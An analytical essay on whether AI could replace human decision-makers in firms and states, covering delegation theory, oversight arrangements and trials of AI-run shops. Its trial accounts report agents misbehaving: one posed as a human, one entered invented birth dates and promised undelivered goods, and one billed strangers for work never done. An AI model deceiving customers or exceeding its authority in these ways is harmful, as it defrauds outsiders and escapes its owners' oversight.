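# Could AI make human decision-makers obsolete in firms and states, and what would "human in the loop" have to preserve?

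## What it means for a person to make a decision, and to be in the loop

Banks, insurers, employers and welfare offices have used software to help them decide things for decades. For most of that time, the software sorted and scored cases, and a person took over from there. Current artificial intelligence (AI) systems can also read an application, weigh it, write the reply and send the money. This raises the question of whether firms and governments will go on needing people to make their decisions at all. It is also why laws and sales brochures often promise a "human in the loop", meaning roughly that a person stays involved in what the machine does. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, quote a typical definition, "human input in the algorithmic decision-making process at some level", and call it so vague as to be practically meaningless. The criticism is fair, because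 a person who only typed in the applicant's postcode would satisfy that definition.

AI is already common at work, though far from universal. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of US business establishments use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. (The Bureau widened its question in November 2025, so earlier figures are not directly comparable.) Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a running survey of US employees, found that 16% used AI daily at work in August 2026, including 29% in finance, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. These figures do not show who makes the decisions. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 66% of firms that use AI use it solely to augment tasks, and that the leading uses of generative AI are writing,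 document analysis and searching for information. But augmentation includes both a loan officer who asks an AI system to summarize a file and then thinks hard about it, and one who signs whatever the summary points to.

### Four acts in one loan

Suppose a baker asks a bank to lend her $40,000 for a new oven. The bank's software estimates from her accounts that she has a 7% chance of defaulting. The board's policy is that small-business loans should carry a default risk of no more than 5%, so the software marks her application "decline". A clerk looks at the screen and either confirms the decision or changes it. If the clerk approves the loan, the payments department sends the money.

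Four separate acts went into the answer, though people would say afterwards that "the bank decided". Before anyone opened the file, the board had set the goal by settling what the bank lends for and how much risk it will accept. The software then made a recommendation, the clerk approved or rejected it, and the payments department carried out the decision.

The recommendation already combines two of these things. The 7% is a prediction, and it becomes "decline" when someone compares it with the board's 5% limit. The board could have picked another limit, and at 8% the same baker with the same accounts would get her oven. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, write the general warning as prediction ≠ recommendation ≠ decision ≠ execution. They offer this as their own working vocabulary and don't claim that the field has settled on it.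 In practice, when the clerk defers to the software, she also defers to the board, or to whichever employee turned the board's policy into a number.

Economists have long divided decisions in much the same way. To explain why large companies survive although the people who run them own little of them, Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split a decision into initiation (generating proposals), ratification (choosing among them), implementation, and monitoring (measuring and rewarding the performance of the people involved). The first three correspond closely to recommending, approving and carrying out. Fama and Jensen left out goal-setting because they assumed that a company's decisions should serve whoever holds the claim to its profits. That assumption is tolerable for a bank but not for a government, because much of what voters disagree about is what the state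 should aim at. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, do include goal-setting as a separate power. They want people to define an AI system's aims and to have final authority over crucial choices, including the ability to reject or alter the system's output.

From here on, a decision-maker is someone who can choose between outcomes and have the choice take effect, as opposed to someone who only signs or carries it out. The clerk is a decision-maker if she can approve the money for the oven against the software's advice and the money then goes out. She is not one if the bank's system returns every such approval to her for correction until she changes it to a refusal, even if her name is on the letters. The payments department is not one either, because it only carries out the choice. The board decides a different matter, the limit, which affects the outcome for thousands of applicants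 it will never hear of. If a bank lets the software approve and pay out small loans without human review, the software makes the choice in each case, while the board still chooses the limit.

### How authority travels down

Both the clerk and the board hold power that others have delegated to them. Shareholders own the bank and elect its directors, the directors appoint executives, and the executives authorize staff to lend within the policy. States have a longer version of the same chain. Voters elect a legislature or a president, ministers answer to one or the other, and officials act on the ministers' authority. If the baker had applied to a government loan scheme, a minister would have had the board's role and an official the clerk's.

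Fama and Jensen give two reasons for delegating decisions. First, much of the knowledge that bears on a decision is hard to pass along. The clerk may know that roadworks outside the bakery will end in June and that trade will then recover, but the board does not, and it could not know such things about every borrower. Second, thousands of shareholders cannot all vote on each loan, and most of them would not be qualified to. They keep the formal right to decide only a few matters, such as a merger or the election of directors.

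When people delegate decisions, those who decide no longer bear most of the loss from deciding badly. Fama and Jensen argue that organizations survive this by having some people propose and carry out decisions while others approve and monitor them. Small firms where one owner does everything don't need this separation, because the owner's own money is at stake.

Software can act at any link in this chain. It can score the baker, as above, but also approve her loan, pay it out, or monitor the clerks who handle borrowers like her. Near the top, it can draft the lending policy, or search past loans for the risk limit that would have earned the most, for the board to adopt. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps using tools such as email, payments or software. It could handle several links at once by requesting the baker's accounts, scoring them, approving the loan and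 transferring the money. By Fama and Jensen's reasoning, this arrangement most needs an outside check, because a single party proposes, approves and carries out the loan, and loses nothing if the baker defaults. Requiring a clerk to approve each loan is a long-established check of this kind.

Whether the remedy works depends on the distinction that Aghion and Tirole (1997) draw in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, effective control over what happens. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, that top executives may dominate the board, and that those executives often rubber-stamp their divisions' proposals. A country's president actually controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

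Their explanation is about information, and they put it in a small model. A superior has the right to choose among projects, and a subordinate suggests one. Write *E* for the probability that the superior finds out what the projects are worth, and *e* for the probability that the subordinate does. Let *B* be the profit from the project the superior would like best, and α the fraction of *B* she can expect if the subordinate's favorite goes ahead instead. Her expected payoff is

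*E·B* + (1 − *E*)·*e*·α·*B*

minus the cost of the effort she spends on finding out. The term *E·B* covers the cases in which she knows enough to choose for herself. The rest covers the cases in which she does not know, the subordinate does, and she accepts the suggestion because on average it beats both a blind guess and doing nothing. In those cases the subordinate has real authority, and they arise with probability (1 − *E*)·*e*.

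Aghion and Tirole wrote about people, but their arithmetic also applies if software takes the subordinate's place and a clerk takes the superior's. Suppose, for illustration, that the clerk has time to study one file in ten properly, and the software produces a usable score for 95 files in 100. Then *E* is 0.1, *e* is 0.95, and the software's recommendation settles about 86% of the applications, although the clerk signs every one. She need not be lazy or timid for this to happen, because following the software is sensible given what she knows. In the model, the problem gets worse when one person has authority over too many files and too little time for each.

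One of the theory's reasons for giving up the right to overrule a subordinate does not apply to software. A subordinate who expects his superior to overrule him puts less work into finding good projects, but a scoring program runs the same way however often the clerk overrules it. A bank may still have reasons of cost or speed to let the software decide.

### In, on and over the loop

Wilson and colleagues trace the loop in "human in the loop" to engineering diagrams of remotely operated machines, in which sensors send information one way, a controller sends instructions back, and a human supervisor sits on an extension of the circuit. They object that lending has no such circuit, because the answer to the baker does not flow back to all the places the information came from. They also note that the phrase is ambiguous. A colleague who keeps someone "in the loop" informs them and normally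 expects no action, whereas a person in a control loop is steering. Wilson and colleagues want writers to use the metaphor far less. It is probably too widespread to remove, but it becomes usable if we also ask what happens to the loan when the person does nothing.

With a human in the loop, a person must approve each decision before it takes effect, so the baker waits until the clerk has dealt with her file. This is the only arrangement that gives a person the chance to catch every mistake before it hurts an applicant. But the bank can decide applications only as fast as the clerk works, and when they pile up, the easiest step for the clerk to cut is reading the files.

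With a human on the loop, the system approves or refuses loans by itself while a supervisor watches and can halt any decision. This gives the bank the machine's speed while keeping a person able to step in. But the term usually implies, as Wilson and colleagues note, that the supervisor can intervene without being required to, so doing nothing counts as consent. An observer can't tell whether a silent supervisor has checked the decision and agrees with it or has stopped paying attention. The supervisor also has to intervene in time, which is hard if the transfer takes two seconds.

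With a human over the loop, the loan goes ahead and no one is due to review it. People set the system's goals and limits and review its results in aggregate. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement called systemic oversight, in which overseers often work from data gathered over days or weeks and respond by recalibrating, retraining or redesigning the system. Some faults are visible only in aggregate data. A clerk could work through fifty files a day and never notice that the bank refuses bakers in one district twice as often as equally sound bakers in another, but a monthly table would show it. By then, though, this baker will have been refused weeks earlier, and the repair will help later applicants rather than her.

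A bank can use all of these arrangements at once. Liu and Xu recommend dividing the work by risk, with AI deciding low-risk routine matters alone, making proposals under human supervision when the risk is moderate, and only supporting a human decision when the risk is high. This is reasonable, but it leaves open who decides which loans are low-risk, and that decision also determines how many applications a clerk will see.

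### Meaningful and nominal involvement

A person can occupy any of these positions and make no difference. Their involvement is meaningful if they have the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and nominal if they are involved on paper but have no real chance of changing it. The clerk's involvement becomes nominal if she lacks even one of those four things. Her screen might show the score but not the accounts, or her quota might leave her thirty seconds a file. She may never have learned to read a balance sheet, or she may need a manager's signature for each disagreement and never get it.

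According to Gaube and colleagues, an overseer must understand enough to recognize that something needs doing and have the causal influence to do it. They warn that an organization creates an illusion of control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Firms can have a motive for creating this illusion, because some rights under European data-protection law apply only to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, as Wilson and colleagues point out.

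A better way to tell the two kinds of involvement apart than counting overrides, the cases in which a person rejects or changes what the system recommended, is to ask whether the baker would have got the money if the clerk had seen good reason to lend it. Override counts are hard to interpret. If a clerk overrides one recommendation in 200, the clerk may be paying little attention, or the software may be right the other 199 times.

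Even a clerk who has everything she needs to make a decision may defer to the software. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output despite contrary evidence. For example, the clerk may read a signed supply contract that would cover the loan repayments, but still decline the loan because the software did. This differs from the rubber-stamping in Aghion and Tirole's model, where she follows the software because she has nothing better to go on. Experiments are needed to measure how often reviewers show automation bias.

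## What "obsolete" could mean, and how businesses run by AI have done

People who predict that AI will make human decision-makers obsolete may mean any of four things:

1. AI decides as well as people do.
2. AI decides well enough, and costs less.
3. No law, bank, supplier or customer insists on a person.
4. People no longer set the goals.

Each of these can hold without the others. Suppose the bank's software judges borrowers as well as the clerk who handled the baker's loan, but the computing for each file costs more than her time. She keeps her job because she is cheaper. If the software judges borrowers a little worse than she does but costs almost nothing, the bank may replace her anyway. In either case, a legal right to have a person reconsider a refusal would keep some clerk at the bank. Hardly any law requires a person to choose the snacks in a vending machine, but people chose them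 until recently because software did it badly.

People can also keep or lose control over goals regardless of who makes the individual decisions. The bank could automate every loan decision while its directors still debate how much risk to take. Or clerks could decide every loan by hand, under a risk limit that the directors adopted from a program's recommendation without reading the recommendation. In the second case, a visitor would see people at every desk and might conclude that nothing had changed.

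Whether AI is good enough for its price comes down to a comparison. Write *V* for what a month of decisions earns the firm and *C* for what the decision-maker costs, with *h* for the human and *a* for the AI. The firm does better with the AI when

*C*ₕ − *C*ₐ > *V*ₕ − *V*ₐ

that is, when the saving is larger than the loss of quality. A buyer who costs a shop $5,000 a month and picks stock that earns $9,000 leaves it with $4,000. An agent that costs $500 and picks stock that earns only $6,000 leaves it with $5,500. The hard part is filling in *C*ₐ honestly. It should include the computing, the hours that staff spend correcting the agent, and an allowance for the rare mistake that costs a great deal.

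Much of the public evidence on quality and cost comes from Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that has AI agents run real and simulated businesses and reports the results. The company has a stake in what those results show. *Andon Labs*, a profile by Y Combinator, one of the company's investors, describes its business as "Autonomous organizations without humans in the loop" and calls the safety that such humans provide a mirage. Andon Labs nevertheless publishes many embarrassing results.

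### Vending machines, real and simulated

In 2025, Andon Labs and Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, had an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop in Anthropic's lunchroom. The trial, called Project Vend, went badly at first. Claudius lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a loss, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. The researchers still thought AI middle managers could plausibly arrive soon because an AI need only be "competitive with human performance at a lower cost", as Perrigo quotes them in TIME. This is the second meaning of obsolete, which is easier to meet than the first.

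For the next phase they gave Claudius a newer model, tools for tracking stock and customers, and a superior, another AI agent called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that Claudius then gave away less and eventually made a profit, but perhaps only because customers had tired of pressing it for deals. If so, the agent had not become much better at refusing people. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* kept manipulating a similar machine in their office until it had given away its whole inventory and gone bankrupt.

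These agents had real power over a small domain. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven machines in the offices of AI companies and related firms, where agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers. When an agent asked, people restocked the shelves and helped with some orders for a fee. According to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026), a Japanese summary of the company's own account, the best models could run such a machine at a profit by the end of 2025.

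Testing in real shops is slow and no two shops are alike, so Andon Labs had also built Vending-Bench, a simulation in which an agent runs a vending machine for a year. When the work began in late 2024, models could barely carry out several actions in a row. Claude Sonnet 3.5 tried to contact the FBI after concluding that someone had hacked its bank account. According to technews, Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, was the first model to beat the human baseline, which IntuitionLabs puts at $844.

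The current version, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location, and the run ends early if it misses the fee for more than ten days in a row. It looks for wholesalers online, bargains with them by email, moves goods from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or try a bait-and-switch, deliveries come late, and unhappy customers demand refunds. The score is the bank balance at the end of the year, averaged over five runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads with $15,514.70, followed by Claude Opus 5 with $11,181.87 and Claude Opus 4.7 with $10,936.76. The record has risen at a nearly constant rate of about $822 a month.

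The AI's $15,514 and the person's $844 come from different versions of the test, and the newer leaderboard ranks models against one another, so the figures don't show that AI is 18 times better than a person at selling snacks. The results do show that the best agents can keep a simple business running through the 3,000 to 6,000 messages of a simulated year, which none could do in late 2024. But the simulation has no landlord, no staff and no journalists trying to make the agent fail.

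### A shop and a café

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco's Cow Hollow district run by an AI agent called Luna. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000, a company card and internet access, and told it to make a profit. Luna, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, designed the brand, chose the stock, set the prices and hours, and interviewed and hired the staff. It keeps track of the shop through security cameras and a phone line. An Axios reporter found that the employees greet customers and restock shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

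Andon Market's post *On Running a Real Business*, written in Luna's voice, describes the agent making dozens of decisions a day about prices, orders, schedules and suppliers, most of them without human input. When tools break or strategy is uncertain, Luna turns to what it calls the Board. By this account, people oversee routine decisions from outside the loop and enter it when the agent asks.

Luna forecast a profit within three months. The founders thought that unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and in August The Next Web reported sales but no profit. Luna had ordered 1,000 toilet-seat covers for the staff bathroom and put 999 of them on sale. It picked a painter for the storefront who lived in Afghanistan. The day after opening, it lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether someone could come in. In June, two visitors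 from a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs while Luna was offline, but nobody had authorized the staff to accept payment. The purchase took about two weeks of email, and the mugs arrived broken. The news site SFGate visited in September and found no customers and a shop losing money fast, according to Slashdot.

The loss alone does not prove that Luna decides worse than a person would. Rent and wages in San Francisco are high, and a human manager with the same lease might have lost money too. Andon Labs has no second shop with a human manager for comparison. Luna's individual mistakes are better evidence, particularly looking for a painter in Afghanistan, which few shopkeepers would do. Misjudging demand for candles is weaker evidence because plenty of shopkeepers make that kind of mistake.

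The company's café in Stockholm, run by an agent called Mona, also opened in April. The title of PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reflects the optimism of its first two weeks. By September both the café and the shop were running at a loss, although Andon Labs said each better model had noticeably improved them, according to technews. Mona did manage some things that some human owners fail at, such as passing an inspection by Sweden's labor authorities, which Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, citing Lukas Petersson, the co-founder who runs Andon Labs.

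Mona also ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When staff objected, it suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. It bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to avoid the problem of fresh ones spoiling. The baristas displayed such purchases to customers on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, finds this funny until it affects people who never agreed to take part. Mona applied to the police for an outdoor seating permit with a sketch of a street it had never seen, and the police had to send it back. It also sent suppliers repeated emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to undo its own orders. Willison, a programmer, wants a person to approve any action that affects outsiders. His objection is ethical, but the café's accounts also understate the cost of running it with AI, because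 they leave out the time the police and suppliers spent dealing with Mona's mistakes.

### Fifteen businesses in 77 hours

In December 2026 Andon Labs published MMM-Bench (short for "Make Me a Million-Bench"), a test in which three leading models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The 15 businesses traded for 77 hours from November 30. Faisal (2026) describes the design in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The agents thought up their own businesses. Each got a bank account, a debit card, a way to take payments, web hosting, a browser and email, and could start other agents to help. They could not contact strangers to find customers. They had to give refunds easily, deliver within 24 hours, and sell something that a customer could not get by asking a chatbot.

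All 15 lost money. The table combines Faisal's revenue figures with the results for each business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Smallest and largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0 | $0 | $89 | $18 and $254 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 11 | $698 | $203 | $95 and $503 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 1 | $128 | $256 | $130 and $311 |

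Astra won while doing very little, spending only about $65 per business on advertising. Andon Labs attributes its result to a calculation that doing nothing would be most profitable. According to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), a Chinese account of the test, that calculation was based more on pessimism than on data. It was still correct, because leaving the $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all 15 businesses. Ranking agents by profit over three days favors those that refuse to do business, which few owners would want from a manager.

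Claude was the only model that sold steadily, mostly energy-code reports for builders and same-day funeral programs. The funeral business took in $338 but lost $503, and without it Claude's average loss would fall from $203 to about $128. With five businesses per model and differences this large within each group, the order of second and third place could easily be luck.

Seventy-seven hours was long enough to show that an agent can open a business, and to reveal bad conduct. Each model could devise an offer, put up a website and buy advertising, and two of them persuaded strangers to pay. Gemini twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have, whereas Claude refused to give a false date. The forms are also evidence about the third meaning of "obsolete", because they are designed for people and an agent cannot honestly give a date of birth.

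The test cannot show whether any of these businesses would have become profitable. A new business has most of its costs before most of its income, and three days is too short to build a reputation or win repeat customers. Many human founders would also have been losing money by then, but no one ran the same test with five human founders given $1,000 each. The closest human comparison is the share of advertising clicks that led to purchases, which was 1.7% for Claude and roughly 4% for a typical human-run business. That suggests the agent is worse at selling, although a site in its first week is not a typical business. Three days is also too short to reveal slow failures like those at Andon Market, such as losing track of a policy months after writing it.

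The published losses also leave out the cost of computing, which could decide whether AI is the cheaper option. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) reports that cost for a similar trial in September. Seven models had $300 each, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing. They spent about $360 on purchases, and running the models cost about $2,800, or $400 per agent for three days. The price of computing may fall, but at that rate an agent costs about $4,000 a month, enough to pay a person in many parts of the world. Almost all of these agents also chose to sleep through most of the trial.

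In the same trial, a Chinese model, Qwen 3.8, sent so many unsolicited emails that its providers blocked it. It then resorted to billing strangers $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices at once, but an owner who was not watching would have faced angry strangers and perhaps prosecution. An earlier test, Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business—and Lost $447*, gave an agent an existing phone app to run for 24 hours. The app gained five users and no revenue.

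### Buying a business that already works

Skyfall AI, another San Francisco startup, avoids the problem of the first three days by buying businesses that already have customers. Its network of agents, Steve-001, runs three small digital businesses. *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one business has increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's is 3% below its level at purchase, and the third is too new to judge.

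These are the best results anyone has reported for AI running a real company larger than a vending machine, but one success, one slight decline and one missing result don't settle much. The results also come from the company that sells the system. They measure revenue, which a business can double by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. Skyfall also chose which companies to buy, and an owner with fresh money and attention might have doubled a neglected company's revenue without any AI.

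A human owner sets Skyfall's direction and approves the most important decisions. The agents may have replaced the people who used to run the website and the marketing, but by design they have not replaced the owner. How much the owner still decides depends on which decisions count as most important and how often the owner says no. Stanciuc describes a problem that may explain why Skyfall keeps a person in this role. During a routine website update, two agents passed the same task back and forth because neither took responsibility for it and one lacked the access to do it. The system eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent would step in.

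### Who fired the employee?

In August 2026 Andon Market dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The title of Perrigo (2026), *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One*, attributes the dismissal to the AI, but the sequence of events is less clear-cut.

Months earlier, Luna had written the rule into the attendance policy of an employee handbook, which then disappeared from Luna's memory for reasons Andon Labs could not explain. While the worker kept arriving late, Luna issued warnings and arranged extra training, but did nothing about their contract.

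A staff member at Andon Labs raised the question by asking Luna to search its memory for its own rules and then assess whether the worker was still a good fit. Luna recommended a formal warning, but agreed to dismissal after the staff member told it that the worker had already had warnings and prompted it again, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… misanthropic*.

People also approved the dismissal. The Next Web reports that staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, reports that Luna went through the termination procedure and told the worker and the rest of the staff. Both accounts could be true if Luna delivered the news and the lab made it official. Andon Labs employs everyone at the shop, with guaranteed pay, so legally the lab dismissed the worker.

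Andon Labs could keep the worker whatever Luna recommended, and Luna could not dismiss anyone without the lab's agreement. The lab was therefore the decision-maker, and Luna was an adviser. Petersson has said that the lab would step in over an illegal or unethical decision.

There is still a reasonable case for the headline. In many companies, the personnel department asks a manager about an employee's attendance, the manager recommends dismissal, the department signs, and everyone says the manager fired the employee. Aghion and Tirole also argue that the person with the knowledge often has real authority, even when someone else has the formal right to decide. But at Andon Market the people had the knowledge, since they remembered the handbook and the warnings while Luna had to be reminded of both.

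It would help to know what the lab would have done if Luna had kept recommending a warning. The one time Luna recommended something other than dismissal, it was asked again, much as the bank clerk's approvals were returned. The second request did include a relevant fact, and a forgetful human manager would have needed the same reminder. Still, Luna may have approved a decision that people already had in mind, which is the reverse of the usual worry that a human in the loop merely signs off on what the software has decided.

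Petersson concluded that a human boss would probably have fired the worker much sooner. He worries more about later models because he expects developers to train them to pursue goals more ruthlessly. Luna quickly recommended a replacement who had missed the first interview, even though the previous worker had been dismissed for lateness.

### Petersson's forecasts

At a conference for chief operating officers in June 2026, Petersson estimated how many years away various businesses are from running without human decision-makers. Lichtenberg reports that Petersson gave zero years for a vending machine company, perhaps two for something like Walmart, and perhaps five for health care. Petersson has also said that AI will one day run companies completely and employ people.

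The vending machine estimate fits the evidence reasonably well. Agents run these machines at a profit, and Petersson doubts that humans could do much better, although the bankruptcy of the machine at *The Wall Street Journal* suggests that an agent does better when customers aren't trying to cheat it. His estimate for Walmart fits his own company's findings much less well. Two months after he gave it, Luna needed a person to remind it of its own attendance policy in a single shop. Before the conference, an Andon Labs agent called Vendo took orders from about 25 journalists. It lost track of several, recorded purchases that it had not made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before. Petersson conceded that an agent gets overwhelmed when people ask it for a hundred things at once, and Walmart's managers deal with far more than that every hour.

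The best argument for his view is how fast agents have improved. They went from calling the FBI to beating the human baseline within months, and from losing money on a real vending machine to making it within a year. Andon Labs itself reads MMM-Bench as showing that leading models cannot yet run a profitable business alone but are getting close. If shops and cafés follow the same path as vending machines, two years is not absurd. But judgment may not improve as fast as trading does. Anthropic's review of Project Vend found that the agent was still worryingly naive about contracts, security threats and impostors after its losses had mostly stopped, and a larger company has more for a swindler to steal.

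Petersson's phrase "no human decision-makers" also overstates his forecast. He expects top executives to remain, with far fewer colleagues below them. If Walmart changed as he forecasts, it could lose nearly all its managers and still have a few people at the top deciding its purpose. In all of these trials, too, people chose the goal before the agent made any decisions. Andon Labs told Luna to make a profit, and Skyfall's owner sets the direction of its three businesses.

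## Whether competition pushes firms to remove human decision-makers

A company may give its managers' work to AI because its owners like the idea, as Andon Labs' founders do. It may also do so reluctantly, because a rival has already done it and charges less. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that reluctant choices like this could add up to an outcome nobody chose. By gradual disempowerment they mean the loss of human influence step by step, as institutions come to need people less, without any seizure of power by AI. Arranged as premises, the economic part of their argument is:

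1. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute for people in making decisions.
2. Firms that keep slower human decisions lose ground to firms that don't.
3. Owners and regulators do not stop the shift.
4. Firms become unable to reverse it.
5. The economy has served human interests because it needed people's work and judgment.

If all five hold, an economy that no longer needs people will gradually stop serving them.

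All five claims are empirical, but some are much easier to test than others. Researchers can already measure what AI costs and how well it decides, and within some years they could learn whether firms with human reviewers lose customers. What owners and regulators will do, and whether firms could go back, are forecasts about situations that hardly anyone has faced. The claim that the economy served people because it depended on them is a historical explanation, and it is hard to test because, as Kulveit and colleagues note, nobody has seen an economy that runs without human labor.

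### Substitutes and complements

Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to differ from earlier machines. A calculator took over arithmetic, but a person still had to decide what to calculate. AI systems can increasingly make that decision too. A firm can copy an AI system for the price of the computing, while a human expert takes years to train. The law also adds to the cost of employing people by requiring a minimum wage, safe working conditions and social security contributions, none of which an employer owes to software. Legislators could reduce that difference in cost.

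Most of the AI-run businesses described earlier lost money, which suggests that AI is not yet the better manager. Economists have a more basic objection that would apply even if it were, which is that AI and human judgment may be complements rather than substitutes. Having more of one input reduces the need for its substitutes but makes its complements more valuable. A second oven, for example, makes a baker's time more valuable because she can bake more in an hour. If AI and human judgment are complements, better AI will likewise make human decision-makers more valuable.

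Some of the best evidence for this comes from software, where AI use is most advanced. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were quietly using AI. Tools that complete code as the developer types raised the number of commits, or recorded changes to the code, by 40%. Agents that work alongside the developer brought the total rise to 140%, and agents that work unattended brought it to 180%. But developers worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that people can install.

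Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work that follows coding, such as reviewing changes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and this later human effort. The elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another. At zero, no substitution is possible, and below one, economists call the inputs complements.

A simplified version of their model shows how much this matters. Let *A* be the amount of code, *H* the amount of human review and *Y* the amount of finished software. With equal weights, which are an assumption for illustration and not an estimate from the study,

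1/*Y*³ = ½ × 1/*A*³ + ½ × 1/*H*³

The exponent is 3 because the elasticity is 0.25, and 1/0.25 − 1 = 3. Suppose code, review and finished software all start at 1. If code rises by 180%, to 2.8, and review stays at 1, finished software rises only to 1.24. Even unlimited code would not raise it above 1.26.

The same arithmetic also gives firms a strong reason to automate the review. Once code is at 2.8, doubling it again adds about 1% to finished software, while doubling review adds about 83%. A manager who sees this will want to speed up the reviewers or replace them. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, an article for MIT Sloan, Eastwood reports that Demirer advises companies to find where people spend too much of their time and see how AI can help. Demirer thinks AI can clear a bottleneck as long as the process doesn't depend on technical or institutional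 knowledge.

The bottleneck also partly reflects a rule about who may publish software. According to Eastwood, the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the unattended agents because those agents cannot release software directly. The 30% figure therefore excludes them and is more fairly compared with the 140% rise in commits. The gap is still large, but it reflects this rule as well as the value of human judgment.

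Some bottlenecks, such as a shortage of customers, lie outside the firm, and replacing all its reviewers with software would not remove them. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in the big app marketplaces but no rise in the total use of new apps during their first three months. Either the extra apps were poor or customers had not found them yet, and the data are not enough to tell which.

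### Whether slower firms lose

Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to make them uncompetitive. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that each transfer of a decision to AI can look reasonable and well controlled, so a firm could end up removing its people without any manager proposing it.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan doubt that such changes will come as fast as AI improves. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, but they think its effects will come only as fast as people and organizations change. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years because of regulation and safety risks. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued in *AI as Normal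 Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that adoption in high-stakes uses lags decades behind invention, largely for safety reasons.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. Many important business decisions are open-ended. A programmer can find out in seconds whether a program runs, but a bank may need years to learn whether it should have opened a branch in another city. If AI makes these decisions badly, firms that remove people early will be at a competitive disadvantage. For example, a bank could lose more on bad loans approved by software than it saves on clerks.

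Still, this objection is about speed, and Kapoor and colleagues do not want the bottlenecks to last. After identifying a bottleneck in drug testing, they ask how to make testing faster. A delay of decades would give people valuable time to adapt, but human decision-makers could still disappear at the end of it.

The pressure will also vary widely between firms. A bank that earns $300 on a small loan can afford a $4 human review, but a shop that earns $3 on an order cannot. In share trading, a few seconds' delay may cost more than the reviewer's wages.

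Customers could make human decisions profitable by paying extra for them. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect people to keep work whose value lies in status and human connection. Large companies seem to think that buyers find human involvement reassuring. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, quotes the data-analysis software maker Palantir, which calls AI "most effective and most defensible" when it assists human decisions. This public statement of principle does not show what customers would pay. Customers who want human contact may also not mind who makes the decisions. At Andon Market, employees greet shoppers while an AI agent sets the prices.

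Insurers have more reason to care how a firm decides, because they pay for its mistakes. Catalini and colleagues predict that the ability to insure what AI does will become scarce and valuable. But an insurer will want a human reviewer only if the reviewer prevents losses more cheaply than other safeguards do.

### What a $4 review is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how a firm can drop a review that is worth having. Suppose a bank uses software to make loan decisions and pays $4 for a person to review each one. The software gets 1% of decisions wrong. The reviewer catches half of these errors and never spoils a correct decision. Each error costs the bank $500 and costs outsiders, such as a baker wrongly refused a loan, $700. Review then prevents 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005 errors per decision, or one error in every 200 decisions.

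| Per decision | Bank alone | Bank and outsiders together |
|---|---|---|
| Harm from one error | $500 | $1,200 |
| Expected saving from review (0.005 × harm) | $2.50 | $6.00 |
| Cost of review | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Net gain from review | −$1.50 | +$2.00 |

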